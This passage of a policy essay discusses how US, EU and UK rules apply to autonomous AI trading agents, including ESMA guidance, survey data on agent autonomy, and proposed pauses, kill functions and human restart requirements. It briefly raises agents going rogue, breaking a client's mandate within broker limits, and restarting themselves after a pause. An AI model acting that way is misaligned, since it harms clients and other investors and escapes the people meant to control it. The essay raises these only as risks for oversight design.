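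The letter asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a blog post by elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. This is weak evidence of the SEC's position, since the agency may have replied privately or after that date.

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which must pass an assessment before sale and must allow a person to intervene or stop them. According to ESMA's February 2026 briefing, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. The Act's transparency rules may apply to AI that deals directly with people, such as a chat-based agent.

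The EU's financial rules apply to AI trading, although ESMA notes that they do not mention AI specifically. ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their yearly self-assessments and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. It also says that when one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm must ensure compliance with RTS 6. This example involves two firms, but if the same reasoning covers retail clients' agents, their brokers would already have to apply hard blocks to every order and be able to cancel orders.

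### The case that existing rules suffice

Defenders of the current rules can point out that most of the controls in the simulation are familiar. Wang and Saxena note that US and EU rules already require order limits for conventional algorithms, and that EU rules require a kill function. The academic agents they studied fall short of this existing standard. If a regulated broker or adviser connected such an agent to a market without adequate controls, regulators could act under current law. A new rule for AI might add paperwork and go out of date quickly, while a rule about orders applies to any software that sends them.

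Adoption is also at an early stage. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people control, 46% had agents that act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so the share using agents to trade is probably lower. Traders think agents that could replace them are a long way off, partly because an agent might go rogue (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*).

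The case is weaker for clients who run their own agents. The US market access rule protects the broker and the market, and an agent can break its mandate while staying well within the broker's limits, for example by moving $2,000 a week into crypto. Foster and Sherman cite disclosures in which brokers say they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. If the agent trades from a crypto wallet, there may be no broker to apply any rule.

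Rules for individual firms can also fail to address a problem that arises only when many agents act together. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee thinks autonomous agents could amplify market stress even if each works as intended. The committee considers the use of agents in critical financial functions limited for now, and wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give the agents. This approach is sensible for firms that regulators can survey, but riskier for retail agents, because a broker can make them available to millions of customers in a day.

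### The case for client choice

A client can buy a falling stock by hand, lose half the account and carry on trading without anyone's permission. It may seem odd to stop the client's agent from doing the same. A compulsory pause would also be easy to get round, since the client could place the agent's next order by hand. To avoid the interruption, some clients might move to crypto wallets, where they would have less protection.

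Making pauses and reauthorisation optional works best when clients understand what they are choosing and bear the consequences themselves. A client who approves a strategy that could lose 20% has accepted that risk, but not the risk of an agent trading on a frozen price feed or placing an order with an extra zero. Clients also cannot consent on behalf of other investors, whose shares lose value when hundreds of agents sell at once.

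This suggests dividing the controls by whom they protect. Brokers should have to apply order-size limits and an automatic freeze to agents' orders, and clients should not be able to switch these off. A pause triggered by the client's own losses could be on by default, and the client could loosen it after a day's delay. The client would then decide when to restart the agent, and the law would only have to ensure that the agent could not restart itself.

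Requiring a human to restart a paused agent makes more sense when an adviser runs it. The client cannot see the agent and may not learn of a fault until the next statement, while the adviser may be earning fees from its trades. An adviser should therefore be required to have a named person review any pause caused by an unexplained fault or a breach of the mandate, and sign the decision to restart. Exempting pauses caused by ordinary market falls would keep the number of reviews low enough for people to do them properly.
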